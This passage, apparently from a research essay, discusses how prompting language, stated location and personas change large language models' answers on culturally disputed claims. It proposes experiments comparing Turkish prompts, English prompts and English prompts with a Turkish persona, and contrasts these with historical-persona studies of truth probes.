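Language is still a weaker cue than a statement of where the user lives. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* used questions with two options, one American and one local. Asked in Turkish, Gemma 2 9B chose the local answer 56 percent of the time, barely above chance, but 91 percent of the time when the prompt included "I live in Turkey". For Russian the figures were 55 and 86 percent. Adding one local word, such as the name of a dish or a city, closed much of the gap. The disputed claims often contain such words. The name "Popov", for example,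 may prompt a Russian answer even in English, which would make the English and Russian scores more alike than they would be without it.

Giving a model a persona also produces different answers from prompting it in another language. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, put 600 questions about personal relationships to eight models. For each of 12 languages, they compared answers written in that language and then translated into English with answers written in English by a model told to be a native speaker of that language. When the models had to choose a course of action, those answering in English with a persona were more likely to recommend confrontation and less likely to recommend a gentler alternative. Asking a model in English to "answer as a Turkish speaker" therefore can't replace asking it in Turkish.

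A persona would still be a useful extra condition. A researcher could score the statement about human evolution in English, in Turkish, and in English with a Turkish persona. If the score fell about equally in Turkish and in English with the persona, role-play could plausibly explain both drops. If it fell only in Turkish, the cause would more likely be specific to the language, such as a separately stored answer or weaker knowledge. Adding an American persona to the Turkish prompt would be less informative, since a model may ignore a stated nationality when the language suggests another.

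### Where eras and languages differ

A model with a historical persona has been instructed or trained to speak in character, whereas a person who asks a factual question in Turkish presumably just wants the truth. If the probe's score still followed local opinion, instruction-following wouldn't explain it. The small protection gap under prompting therefore doesn't guarantee that language has a small effect, because a model may keep an assigned role separate from its other knowledge without doing the same for a language.

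Historical personas and languages also differ in the text a model learns them from. A model learns about Darwin's beliefs largely from modern writing, much of which says that the aether doesn't exist. In contrast, much of the text in a given language may assert a local belief without mentioning that anyone disputes it. The experiments with artificial languages suggest that a model can then store a separate answer for each language. Training on text that asserts a belief is closer to character training than to a persona prompt, and character training moved the truth reading further than prompting did. A better historical analogue would be a model trained on both modern text and large amounts of text written before 1882, with the period of each text clearly marked.

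Labels are easier to defend in the historical study, because hardly anyone alive will object when a researcher labels the aether theory false. When beliefs differ between languages, people who hold the disputed belief can contest the label, and some of them may be right. But researchers can also survey living speakers, such as Turkish speakers, about what they believe, whereas the historical study had to rely on Claude's guess about what Darwin's contemporaries believed.
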